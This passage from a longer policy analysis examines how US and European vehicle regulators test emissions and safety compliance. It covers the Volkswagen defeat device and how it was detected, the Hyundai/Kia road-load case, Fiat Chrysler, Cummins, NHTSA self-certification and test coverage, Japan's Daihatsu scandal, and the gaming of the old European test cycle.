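The threshold for compulsory follow-up testing is high. A manufacturer must run a stricter second round only if at least half of the tested cars in a group fail and their average emissions exceed 1.3 times the limit. If 20% of the cars of some design exceed the limit and the manufacturer tests three, the chance that at least two fail is about 10%, and even then the average might be too low to require a second round. The EPA receives all the data, so it can still act on weaker evidence. In 2007 one manufacturer, BMW, had to run the second round and then voluntarily recalled cars.

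The EPA and the manufacturers also mostly used the standard test cycles when they tested customers' cars, so a car with a defeat device could pass at every stage.

### Hyundai, Kia and the force on the rollers

A re-test can also go wrong because it depends on numbers that the manufacturer supplies. A car on a dynamometer stands still, so the machine has to resist the turning wheels with the force the car would meet on a road. This force, called the road load, comes from air resistance, the tyres and friction in the drivetrain. The manufacturer reports it to the EPA along with the car's weight.

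One way to measure road load is to let the car coast in neutral on a track and record how quickly it slows. Force equals mass times deceleration, so if a 1,500-kilogram car at a given speed loses 0.30 metres per second every second, the road load at that speed is 450 newtons. With a light tailwind it might lose only 0.27, which gives 405 newtons, or 10% too little. If the manufacturer sets its rollers to 405, its fuel-economy figure will be too high. If the EPA uses the same setting, its laboratory will get the same inflated figure, however carefully it runs the test.

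The affiliated carmakers Hyundai and Kia overstated the fuel economy of their cars through errors of this kind. In 2012, after the EPA found the discrepancy, they lowered the mileage ratings of many recent models. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty over about 1.2 million vehicles that emitted more greenhouse gases than the companies had certified. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) attributes a $100 million penalty to "road-load" audits, in which the agency checked the resistance figures, but it doesn't name the companies. Understating road load makes a car's emissions look lower and its fuel economy look better.

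In the deterrence condition, d for this error was close to zero as long as the EPA reused the companies' figures. The audits worked because the agency checked an input that it had been taking on trust. The deterioration factor is another such input, and the tests of customers' cars check it.

### The position in 2026

In February 2026 the EPA rescinded all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles and the associated testing and reporting requirements. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the decision does not affect the limits on conventional pollutants or the fuel-economy standards, which NHTSA administers under a separate law. The sheet doesn't mention fuel-economy labels, but they are based on energy legislation rather than the rescinded standards. In July 2026, *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, in the online edition of the federal rules (eCFR), still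 contained the pollutant standards and the definition of a defeat device.

The change probably removes less laboratory work than it might seem. Manufacturers calculate fuel economy from the same exhaust tests that measure pollution. The EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, updated in December 2025, lists checking fuel-economy results among the Ann Arbor laboratory's tasks. A company that understated its road load today would still misreport pollution and fuel economy. But the government would need different grounds for a case like the one against Hyundai and Kia, which concerned greenhouse gases.

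The pollutant limits may loosen too. Guillén (2026), in *EPA punts tailpipe emissions standards*, reported that in May 2026 the EPA proposed delaying the stricter "Tier 4" standards, which were due to begin with model year 2027, and that it plans to rewrite them afterwards. Looser limits would give manufacturers less reason to game the tests but would also allow more pollution.

The EPA Office of Inspector General found in 2018 that the agency had no more staff working on car and light-truck compliance than in 2012, even though certificate applications and the number of vehicles on the road had both increased. The extra tests that the agency introduced after the Volkswagen scandal had added further to their workload.

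## Why did US government tests miss Volkswagen's cheating, and what changed?

Starting with model year 2009, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides in normal driving, and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and aggravate asthma. The EPA certified these models year after year without discovering the software.

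### How the cars recognised a test

The EPA's main city test cycle lasts 1,874 seconds, and the regulations fix how fast the car must accelerate and slow down throughout. Nobody has to steer, because the car is on rollers. In its notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the EPA alleged that the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Together these readings matched the federal test closely enough for the software to recognise it. When the software didn't detect a test, the car controlled nitrogen oxides much less.

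The EPA's re-tests used the same published cycles, so they reproduced Volkswagen's clean results. In the deterrence condition, d was zero.

### A study that hoped to find clean diesels

The tests that exposed the cars were originally meant to show European lawmakers that cleaner diesels were feasible, according to a timeline by West Virginia University's engine-emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted four to seven times the European limits for nitrogen oxides. Diesels sold in the United States seemed a good example of cleaner cars because they had to meet stricter limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which wanted the evidence, hired the university to measure some for about $69,387, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

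*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three vehicles. One had a trap that stores nitrogen oxides and periodically breaks them down, and the other two injected a urea solution into the exhaust. The team scanned each vehicle's computer for faults and found none. All three had covered less than 15,000 miles, so worn-out parts were unlikely to explain any high emissions.

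Each vehicle carried portable equipment that measured its exhaust as it drove. The five routes covered a highway near Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road up to Mount Baldy. Two of the vehicles also ran the standard city cycle at the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

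| Vehicle | Emission control | Standard cycle in the laboratory | Five routes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Vehicle A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Cold starts could not explain the gap, because engines usually pollute more when cold and only the laboratory cycle included a cold start. The team had also checked the portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments. Vehicle C's results made it harder to blame American roads or diesel technology in general, though its emissions on the mountain road were also high.

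The team then drove vehicle B for nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met it when the car was cruising on flat ground. The car could also have passed an on-road test of gentle highway driving.

Thompson and colleagues cautioned that their conclusions applied only to these three vehicles. In their summary, they did not name a manufacturer or allege cheating. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two worst performers were Volkswagens.

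### From the study to the notice of violation

The university delivered its report in May 2014. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall that December, but the recall did not satisfy the regulators. The company did not admit that the cars had a second engine setting until the agencies demanded an explanation, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015). Its engineers made the admission to California's regulator on 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the report.

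Volkswagen was hiding the cheating from regulators during this time. In the plea agreement described in the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*, the company accepted charges that included this concealment and the destruction of documents. The road measurements had given regulators a large discrepancy that Volkswagen could not explain honestly without admitting to the software. They did not prove a violation by themselves, because three vehicles were a small sample and the EPA's limits applied to laboratory cycles.

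Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 per vehicle, on top of the cost of repairs and buybacks. A penalty this large should have deterred cheating, but only if the company had expected to be caught.

### Why the EPA missed it

When its Office of Inspector General asked why it had missed the cheating, the EPA gave three reasons. Diesels were a very small share of cars and did not seem to merit extra oversight. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, though the law required it to. The EPA had also re-tested cars using only standard test cycles.

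The small number of diesels is a sensible reason to spend less on testing them, but it doesn't account for how much a manufacturer can gain by cheating. Diesel engines often run more efficiently at settings that produce more nitrogen oxides, while gasoline engines tend to be most efficient when they run clean, so a diesel maker has more reason to turn down the emissions controls. More money for the usual tests would not have helped much. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA office responsible, told Congress, "I'm not going to blame our budget," according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA should be 'fired' for missing VW scheme*.

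The disclosure rule requires a manufacturer applying for a certificate to list every part of the design that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emission controls in response. Such a feature is a defeat device if it reduces emission control in normal use, unless the standard tests substantially include the conditions in which it operates, it protects the vehicle from damage or accident, it operates only while the engine starts, or an emergency vehicle needs it. Disclosure was unlikely to catch Volkswagen because a company that intends to cheat will leave its defeat device off the list.

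The reliance on standard test cycles is the most convincing explanation. Outside experts told the auditors that there had been no clear red flag, and that people had assumed heavy US penalties and reputational damage would deter fraud. But roadside sensors in Colorado, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, though analysts noticed this only when they looked back at the data. The EPA used such data occasionally, partly because there was so much of it and its quality was uncertain.

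### Forty years of warnings

The EPA had known about defeat devices since the 1970s. Its list of earlier cases begins in 1973 with Chrysler, Toyota and General Motors, over temperature sensors. A 1974 case involved Volkswagen itself, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. General Motors had put undisclosed fuelling strategies in 470,000 Cadillacs by 1995, and in 1998 the agency took action against Ford over 60,000 vans. Other cases concerned the self-diagnosis systems that warn drivers about faults. The EPA acknowledges that some of these companies may have made poor design decisions without intending to deceive anyone.

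The EPA responded with guidance in 1972 and 1978, and in 1998 it ordered manufacturers to disclose and justify each relevant feature. It also gradually increased the number of standard test cycles from one to five. The added cycles covered more kinds of driving, which made it harder to pass with controls that worked only at moderate speeds and temperatures. But the EPA published all five cycles, and a manufacturer that could program a car to recognise one could presumably program it to recognise the others.

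In the closest precedent, seven makers of heavy diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, used electronic controls in the 1990s that saved fuel at highway speeds but let nitrogen oxides exceed the limits. They agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion. The EPA then added a laboratory test of steady highway driving and limits that applied on the road, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Demonstrates Effective Controls for Its On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance Program* (2019). Manufacturers had to measure emissions from customers' trucks with portable equipment and report the results.

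These changes took full effect in 2007, shortly before the first of the cheating Volkswagens went on sale. By then, the EPA had already seen diesel makers use software that saved fuel but raised emissions, and it had responded by measuring trucks on the road. It did not do the same when it re-tested diesel cars, even though their makers had a similar incentive.

### Special testing

On 25 September 2015, a week after the first Volkswagen notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. In what the agency calls "special testing", engineers can alter a standard test cycle, use a new one or drive the car on the road with portable measuring equipment.

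Suppose a car emits half the limit on the standard cycle. An engineer then runs the same stretches of driving in a different order, or lets the engine run for longer first. Without cheating software, the car's emissions would change somewhat, because engines respond to temperature and load. If emissions rise tenfold, the software is probably responding to the test. A cheating manufacturer would have to anticipate every variation to avoid getting caught, and it doesn't know which ones the EPA will choose.

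The secrecy creates a legal difficulty, since a company can reasonably object to failing a test with no published limit. The disclosure rule helps because a special test then only has to lead investigators to the software. If they find a feature that the manufacturer left out of its application, the car differs from the one the EPA certified, and selling it is illegal whether or not the feature also counts as a defeat device. The rule did almost nothing to help detect Volkswagen's fraud, but it makes cheating much easier to prosecute once a test has exposed it.

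### What special testing caught

By 2 November 2015, less than six weeks after the announcement, regulators had evidence against Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels. The California Air Resources Board's *Defeat Device Screening* (2015), a letter to the company, reported that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg had behaved on the state's unconventional test cycles like the cars Volkswagen had already admitted to rigging. The EPA and the Canadian government obtained similar evidence from another Touareg and a Porsche Cayenne. Volkswagen then told the EPA that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had the defeat device.

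Volkswagen had just confessed to cheating on a smaller engine, which gave the regulators a strong hint about where to look. The Fiat Chrysler case is better evidence that the method can find a cheat nobody has confessed to. The EPA was screening every 2015 and 2016 light diesel model, according to a press release reproduced in ScienceBlog's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Additional Clean Air Act Violations* (2015). According to EPA's *FCA Clean Air Act Settlement FAQs* (2019), this testing at the Ann Arbor laboratory exposed software in 101,482 Ram 1500 pickups and Jeep Grand Cherokees from model years 2014 to 2016.

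The government alleged that the vehicles had at least eight undisclosed software features, one or more of which was a defeat device. The vehicles met the limits on the standard tests but emitted much more in some normal driving. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay a $305 million civil penalty, about $3,000 per vehicle, and to repair the software. The settlement also required it to separate the staff who test emissions from those who design vehicles, and to have a third party test new models on the road, according to EPA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Clean Air Act Civil Settlement Information Sheet* (2019).

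Cummins, one of the seven engine makers from the 1990s, faced a still larger case in January 2024, when the government announced a $1.675 billion civil penalty over engines in Ram 2500 and 3500 pickups. It alleged that about 630,000 of them, from model years 2013 to 2019, had defeat devices. Cummins had told investors in April 2019 that the EPA and California had raised concerns while discussing certification of its 2019 pickup engines. The discovery therefore came during the regulators' own review, though it isn't clear that a special test prompted their concerns.

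### Is "reasonable assurance" justified?

In May 2018 the EPA's inspector general concluded that the agency's improved controls gave "reasonable assurance" of detecting and preventing fraud in cars and light trucks. The auditors used a standard framework for judging how government agencies manage risk. They interviewed staff and outside experts, read procedures and visited the laboratory. They confirmed that the EPA was doing more special testing and had caught other manufacturers.

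This is good evidence that the EPA could now catch a car like Volkswagen's if it tested one, but much weaker evidence that manufacturers were cheating less. Detections can rise because tests have improved or because more companies are cheating, and the audit had no measurement that could distinguish the two. It found that the compliance division had no comprehensive measures of its own success. The EPA says that the vast majority of manufacturers passed its expanded testing, but it gave no count with that statement.

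The EPA could check for cheating more directly by running special tests on a random sample of new models every year and publishing the share that fail. If that share fell while the tests stayed equally demanding, it would suggest fewer cars had hidden features. The EPA would have to keep varying the details of the tests, and a few dozen models a year might be too few to detect a change in something as rare as fraud. Even so, the results would be better evidence about cheating than a review of procedures.

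The Cummins case suggests that the 2018 audit's verdict was somewhat generous. The audit covered trucks of up to 14,000 pounds, including these pickups, and the alleged cheating continued into model year 2019. The auditors had promised only reasonable assurance, so one large case doesn't refute them. But the case involves 630,000 vehicles, more than Volkswagen sold with its device in the United States, and some of them were sold after special testing had begun.

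The auditors also worried that special testing might not last. The EPA had no written procedures for including it in routine checks, which would make it easier to drop when money was short. The auditors recommended that the EPA write these procedures, set performance measures and formally assess risks. The EPA agreed and planned to have the measures fully in place by March 2021.

### The same verdict for trucks

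The 2019 audit of heavy vehicles also found the controls effective but found no comprehensive measures of success. It showed that when the laboratory concentrated on diesel cars in response to Volkswagen, it did little testing of trucks, although the few truck tests it ran found problems. The EPA had a fixed number of portable measuring units, and its staff for heavy vehicles had shrunk while their workload grew.

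The on-road limits introduced after the 1990s scandal applied only when an engine stayed within a defined range of speeds and loads for at least 30 seconds, and they excluded some temperatures and altitudes. Outside experts told the auditors that manufacturers could program engines around these conditions and that most driving took place outside them. A customer's truck could therefore pass an on-road test and still pollute heavily for much of the day. The experts, along with California and EPA staff, preferred a method closer to Europe's, which averages emissions over a set amount of work by the engine. The EPA had recognised its rule's limitations since 2004, but it told the auditors that the alternative still had technical problems.

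## How well does self-certification of vehicle safety work in the United States?

Carmakers must show the EPA their emissions results before they sell a new model, but they don't have to show NHTSA any safety results. NHTSA only finds out whether the company was right to certify the car if the agency buys and tests one, or if problems turn up on the road.

### What the manufacturer certifies

The law imposes two separate duties, as NHTSA explained in the 2020 notice that withdrew its advice to Google. The car must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, of which there are more than 60, and the manufacturer must use reasonable care in certifying that it does. A manufacturer that used reasonable care but still certified noncompliant cars must recall them, though its care may spare it a fine.

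One of the standards limits how far a crash at up to 35 mph may compress the chest of a belted dummy the size of an average man. It also specifies how NHTSA will prepare the car and run the crash. If NHTSA can run that test, the result decides whether the car complies. But NHTSA has let manufacturers certify their cars using other evidence since at least the early 1970s. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on a company's resources, so NHTSA might expect less evidence from a small manufacturer than from a large one. Both manufacturers' cars carry the same label, so buyers can't see this difference.

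The manufacturer bears the risk if its simulation is wrong. It also can't safely design to NHTSA's laboratory instructions. NHTSA warns that the instructions may be milder than the standard and that the agency can change them without notice, and it advises companies to test more stringently than it does.

### From the dealership to a recall

Each year NHTSA chooses which standards and products to test. It described the selection as random in 2013, but NHTSA's *Annual Motor Vehicle and Child Restraint Compliance Information Requests* (2025) lists reasons for picking a product, including high sales, a new design, new technology and earlier failures. In the same notice, NHTSA proposed sending a standard annual questionnaire to about 26 vehicle manufacturers and 40 child-seat makers, asking what they plan to sell and how it meets the standards. It expects each company to spend about 22 hours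 answering, which suggests that the American system demands little paperwork.

If a car fails a test at the contract laboratory, the manufacturer can dispute the test in the ways described earlier, and an NHTSA engineer analyses the data. If the evidence is strong, NHTSA opens a formal investigation and asks the manufacturer for the data behind its certificate. It may then tell the manufacturer that a recall seems necessary. If the manufacturer refuses to recall the car, NHTSA makes an initial decision, holds a public hearing, issues a final decision and, if necessary, goes to court.

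Manufacturers usually start a recall before NHTSA orders one. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1986), an audit by Congress's watchdog, counted 806 recalls for breaches of the standards since 1966. Manufacturers began 59% of them unprompted and the rest after NHTSA had started investigating, so NHTSA had not had to order any.

BMW's certification of the Mini Cooper shows how a manufacturer can choose the wrong evidence. A two-door Mini failed NHTSA's side-impact test in October 2014, according to Claims Journal (2015), and BMW replied that the car had the wrong weight rating and would pass at the right one. The company had certified the Cooper using data from the heavier Cooper S, according to *BMW Fined $40 Million For Mini Cooper Recalls*. It recalled some cars to add foam padding, but it also recalled Coopers only to put a higher weight rating on the label, which could make a car comply without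 making it safer. In July 2015 NHTSA crash-tested a Cooper S, which also failed.

BMW settled in December 2015 for $40 million. Only $10 million of this was a fine, according to Fortune (2015). BMW had to spend at least another $10 million to meet the settlement's terms, and it would owe the remaining $20 million only if it broke those terms or committed other violations.

The investigation behind the settlement was about whether BMW had acted within five days of learning that the cars failed, not whether it had been careless in certifying them. In 2024, NHTSA imposed a much larger penalty of $165 million on Ford, also for a slow recall and incomplete information, in that case over faulty rear-view cameras. Fines like these give a company a strong reason to report problems it knows about, but less reason to look for others.

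### How much NHTSA tests

NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics* list 118 vehicle tests in the year to March 2025, along with 373 tests of equipment such as child seats and motorcycle helmets. In calendar year 2023, there were 117 vehicle tests and 398 equipment tests. NHTSA doesn't give the number of failures or the standards covered, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these figures. In one year in the mid-1980s, NHTSA selected 130 vehicles for testing. The older and newer counts may not be strictly comparable, but vehicle testing doesn't seem to have grown in 40 years, even though the number of standards has risen from 49 to more than 60.

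NHTSA (2025) credits its compliance tests with recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and items of equipment since 2022. A few hundred tests a year can have this effect because one failed test can lead to the recall of a whole production run. But these recalls are a small share of the total, which was more than 35 million vehicles and items in 2024 alone.

By a crude estimate, a given model has about a 4% chance of facing a test that could catch a violation of a given standard during a five-year production run. GAO put the market at about 400 combinations of make and model, and 36 of the standards applied to vehicles at the time, which makes 14,400 pairs of a model and a standard. In a year, 118 tests would cover 0.8% of those pairs. The true coverage is probably higher, because some standards don't apply to every vehicle and NHTSA favours cars that sell well.

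Suppose a carmaker saves $5 per car by leaving out a part that one standard effectively requires, and builds 500,000 cars, for a gain of $2.5 million. If NHTSA tests the car, it will very probably notice the violation (say d = 0.9), because it buys the car from a dealer and measures the crash directly. A recall at $150 per car would cost $75 million. With a 0.04 chance of a test, the expected penalty is 0.04 × 0.9 × $75 million = $2.7 million, just enough to deter the company.

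A real carmaker would also worry about lawsuits, whistleblowers and the roughly 80,000 complaints that NHTSA receives from the public each year. Complaints help most with faults that drivers notice, such as stalling engines, but drivers won't notice that a car's side structure is slightly too weak.

### What the auditors found

The 4% in this example assumes that NHTSA spreads its tests evenly over the standards, but GAO found that it did not. NHTSA checked ten of its 49 standards by visual inspection. Of the 39 that needed a test, it had not tested ten for at least five fiscal years and had never tested another three, which covered motorcycle brakes, warning devices and the protection of occupants who hit the car's interior. It had last tested the standard for protecting drivers from the steering column in 1968.

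A limited budget justifies skipping some standards each year, but not skipping the same ones every year. When NHTSA last tested them, eight of the 13 neglected standards had higher failure rates than 18 of the 29 it tested between 1980 and 1984. Staff doubted they could prove violations of some neglected standards, and expected few failures and small fines from others. They thought the standard on concealed headlamps applied to few cars, but GAO found ten then-current models with them, including the Honda Accord and the Toyota Corolla. NHTSA also chose some standards to test partly to keep its contract laboratories in business.

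The Transportation Department, which includes NHTSA, replied that the testing programme had enough money and could deter violations without covering every standard and every model each year. That is correct but incomplete, because manufacturers could have worked out from the published test results which standards NHTSA never tested.

The penalties were also small. Over five fiscal years NHTSA collected 45 fines averaging $4,089, although the law allowed up to $800,000 for a related series of violations. Of the 223 closed investigations GAO reviewed, 97 had taken between a year and a half and seven years.

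Congress later required the Department of Transportation to keep a five-year plan for testing the standards, although the department may change its priorities at any time. More recently, the department's inspector general reviewed the programme again in report ST2022009. It found that NHTSA had no documented procedures or training for reviewing its contractors' test reports and had not put guidance for compliance investigations into practice. NHTSA agreed to all six recommendations.

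The weak review of test reports is worrying because NHTSA relies on outside laboratories to run the tests. The engineer who reads a laboratory's report is the main safeguard against its mistakes, and engineers without common procedures might reach different conclusions. The finding is about process, so it doesn't measure how many unsafe cars NHTSA missed. A second audit, by the Department of Transportation OIG (2023), found similar gaps in NHTSA's defect investigations, which are separate from its compliance tests.

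### Fewer staff and less money

NHTSA has shrunk since these audits, from a peak of 790 active employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). One round of dismissals in February 2025 included people who worked on the safety of vehicle automation, according to the law firm Reinhart's *As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls*.

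NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows full-time posts falling from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026, a real loss of a quarter of the workforce. The further drop to 544 in 2027 is mostly an accounting change, because the department is moving 59 posts into a central fund.

Spending on compliance testing has also fallen. NHTSA spent $14.8 million on it in 2024 and had $12.5 million for it in 2025. For 2026, the administration requested $8.5 million, while seeking more for defect investigations. Congress then approved $15.7 million for all of NHTSA's enforcement programmes, about $3 million less than the administration had requested for them.

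It is too early to tell how this has affected compliance, and the usual figures might not show it. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* shows 1,008 recalls in the year to March 2026, close to the 1,073 in 2024. New defect investigations fell to 38, from an average of 49 a year in 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers start many recalls themselves, so the total could stay steady for years after enforcement weakened.

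### Cars without a steering wheel

The 2020 notice let manufacturers certify vehicles that NHTSA can't test with its own procedures. This solved a problem for companies building driverless cars, but it left NHTSA with no standard way to prove a certification wrong. In the deterrence condition, d is close to zero for any standard whose test NHTSA can't run. NHTSA can still ask for a company's evidence and argue about whether the company took reasonable care, but that is a much vaguer question than whether a dummy's chest moved too far.

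The first big dispute involved Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Zoox certified a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals in 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation into the certification the next year. NHTSA closed the case in August 2025 by exempting the vehicle from parts of the standards, and Zoox had to remove its statements that the vehicle complied with them.

The exemption came from a scheme for research and demonstrations that NHTSA had previously used only for imported vehicles, according to Mondaq. In 2025, NHTSA opened the scheme to vehicles built in the United States. It has also proposed changing the standards on gear selectors, windscreen defrosting, wipers and lights to suit vehicles without a human driver. In January 2026, it asked for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer do much for safety, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

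An exemption is a kind of prior approval, because the company applies and the government considers that particular vehicle and can attach conditions. So for its most unusual vehicles, the United States has moved some way towards the prior approval that self-certification was supposed to avoid.

The difficulty comes mainly from NHTSA's slow rulemaking rather than from self-certification. An approval authority with no suitable test would face it too, and might keep the vehicle off the market altogether. By December 2024, NHTSA had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress had required in three laws since 2012. The inspector general found that it missed the 120-day deadline for 87.5% of the petitions on safety standards that it received between March 2016 and December 2020.

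### The case for self-certification

Self-certification saves time and lets companies choose their evidence, which suits an industry that does much of its crash development on computers. The government doesn't share responsibility for the result. Under US law, meeting a federal standard doesn't by itself protect a company from being sued when someone gets hurt, so carmakers have reasons to be careful regardless of NHTSA's test budget.

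The best argument for self-certification is that NHTSA tests the cars that customers buy, and a recall can then reach every car of the same design. The drawback is that faults can be found late. Customers had been driving the Mini for months before NHTSA tested it, and a fault in a model that NHTSA never picks may stay hidden until people are hurt.

NHTSA claims in its 2026 budget request that enforcing the standards prevents "tens of thousands of fatalities every year". Seat belts, airbags and stronger bodies have certainly saved a great many lives. But most carmakers would presumably keep including them if NHTSA stopped testing, so we can't infer much about the value of the tests from the lives these features save.

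### Daihatsu and Toyota

Japan's experience suggests that prior government approval doesn't work much better than self-certification if the approval still rests on the manufacturer's own tests. The Japanese transport ministry must approve a mass-produced model before sale, but manufacturers run many of the tests themselves.

After a whistleblower came forward, Daihatsu, a maker of small cars owned by Toyota, admitted in April 2023 that it had altered the door linings of cars used in side-impact tests. That December, an outside committee reported 174 irregularities, the oldest from 1989, affecting 64 models. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of relying on the car's sensors. The committee blamed very tight development schedules. Daihatsu stopped all its shipments, and Japan's transport ministry cancelled its approval of three small trucks.

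The ministry then ordered other companies to check their own records. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported irregularities. The cases varied widely in seriousness. In one rear-impact test, Toyota had used a barrier weighing 1,800 kilograms instead of the required 1,100, and it argued that this was a harsher test. When a Lexus engine fell short of its target power, engineers adjusted the control software until the test result matched the target.

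Most of the Daihatsu models passed when the ministry re-tested them, and the company resumed production in stages. However, it had to recall about 320,000 cars because the doors might not unlock after a side impact. Much of the cheating had therefore saved time without hiding a dangerous car, but nobody could know that until someone repeated the tests.

NHTSA's method would have dealt well with the airbag timers, because a car from a dealership has no timer and fails the test if its sensors don't work. The heavier barrier, however, might not have been an offence in the United States, where a manufacturer can certify on any reasonable evidence. Some of the conduct revealed in Japan breached the approval procedure, which self-certification largely does without.

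For the same reason, the scandals don't prove that Japanese carmakers cheat more than American ones. Japanese companies had to submit test reports, which can be found to be false decades later, while American carmakers keep their evidence unless NHTSA asks for it. If an engineer at an American carmaker had made up a crash result in 1995 and the car happened to be safe, we would probably never have heard about it.

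### Why death rates don't settle it

In 2023 the United States had about 12 road deaths per 100,000 people. Canada, which also relies on self-certification and has standards much like the American ones, had about five, as did the European Union, which uses type approval. Critics of the American system sometimes cite the number of road deaths, but Canada's rate suggests that self-certification alone doesn't explain the difference.

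Comparing road deaths between countries doesn't show how well self-certification works, because too many other things differ. Americans drive further, often in larger vehicles, and countries also vary in speed limits, drink-driving, seat-belt use, road design and the number of pedestrians. Safety standards differ between Europe and America too, so even a difference caused by the cars could be due to what the rules require rather than who checks compliance. Changes within one country can be just as misleading. According to NHTSA's preliminary figures, US road deaths fell by 8.2% in the first half of 2025, while the agency was losing staff, but the staff cuts aren't a plausible cause of the fall.

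A fairer comparison would take cars at random from dealers in several countries, test each against the standards of the country where it was sold, and count the failures. NHTSA already buys cars from dealers, but it would have to choose some of them at random and publish how many fail.

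## Why did European type approval miss excess emissions before 2015?

Under European type approval, someone other than the manufacturer had to run or witness the tests. Yet by 2015 most new diesels emitted several times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in the laboratory. Carmakers could get these cars approved without falsifying any results, because the test was easy to pass and nobody enforced the ban on defeat devices.

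### Choosing the tester

Under the old system, a carmaker could apply to the approval authority of any of the 28 member states, wherever it designed or built the car. It hired one of that authority's technical services and paid it directly. The service often just watched the tests in the carmaker's own laboratory. The other 27 countries had to allow the model to be sold. A country with doubts could not revoke the approval and normally had to raise them with the authority that had granted it.

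Suppose 27 authorities insist that cars be tested with normally inflated tyres and one accepts tyres pumped hard, which roll more easily. Every carmaker can go to the lenient authority, and its approvals count everywhere, so its reading of the rules becomes the European one. A strict laboratory also risks losing its next contract to a rival. (A later section covers experiments on whether testers behave differently when the firm they test doesn't choose or pay them.)

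The evidence that this competition produced lenient tests is mostly circumstantial. The best-known case is the Fiat 500X, which Italy had approved. After the Volkswagen scandal, German testers found that the car cut back its emission controls after about 22 minutes, while the laboratory test lasted just under 20. Fiat denied breaking the law, and Italy stood by its approval. Germany could only complain to the European Commission, which tried to mediate and then began legal proceedings against Italy in 2017.

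That looks more like a government protecting a national carmaker than a laboratory seeking fees. If fees had been the main problem, we would also expect most of the worst cars to have been approved by a few lenient authorities, but high diesel emissions were common across brands and countries. I suspect competition among testers made the problem somewhat worse, but the loose test was the main cause.

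### How to pass the old test legally

The old test cycle, the New European Driving Cycle, covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 km/h. At one point the car took 26 seconds to accelerate from rest to 50 km/h, which is slower than in normal driving. The laboratory had to be between 20°C and 30°C, and the air conditioning stayed off.

The rules around the test cycle gave carmakers a lot of leeway. A carmaker could start with a fully charged battery, so the engine used little fuel recharging it. It could measure the road load used to set the laboratory rollers by running a carefully prepared car with low-resistance tyres on a smooth track. Test weights went up in steps, so a carmaker could benefit by trimming a car's weight until it fell just inside a lighter class. It could also declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one measured.

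The rules allowed each of these small advantages, and their effects multiply. A hypothetical car might emit 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in a test without them and 150 on the road. If a favourable road load saves 8%, the battery 2% and the final tolerance 4%, the official figure falls to about 112.5 grams. Road emissions then exceed the official figure by 33% instead of 15%.

Carmakers also had a growing reason to use these freedoms. In 2009 the EU set a target of 130 grams per kilometre for the average new car, which applied in full from 2015. A manufacturer whose cars averaged 10 grams over its own target in 2015 would have owed €710 for every car it sold that year.

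### The gap in fuel use

The ICCT, which had commissioned the American road tests of Volkswagens, spent years tracking the gap between official and actual fuel use. It combined records for about a million cars from sources including fuel-card companies, leasing firms, car magazines and a German website where drivers log their fill-ups. Cars sold in 2001 used about 9% more fuel than their official figures, and cars sold in 2015 used about 42% more.

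People who log their fuel use may not be typical drivers, but that would affect the size of the gap more than its growth, unless their habits changed enormously in 14 years. Some of the growth had innocent causes, such as the spread of air conditioning, and some came from technologies like stop-start systems, which do unusually well in a test where the car spends a lot of time stationary.

Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre to about 120, a drop of 30%. Adding the ICCT's gaps to those figures gives roughly 185 and 170, a drop of 8%. On this rough calculation, most of the official improvement did not occur in real driving. A new test cycle began to replace the old one in September 2017.

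### Who gained from the gaming?

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found that car buyers benefited on balance from false fuel ratings, even when they believed the ratings and had to buy more fuel than they expected.

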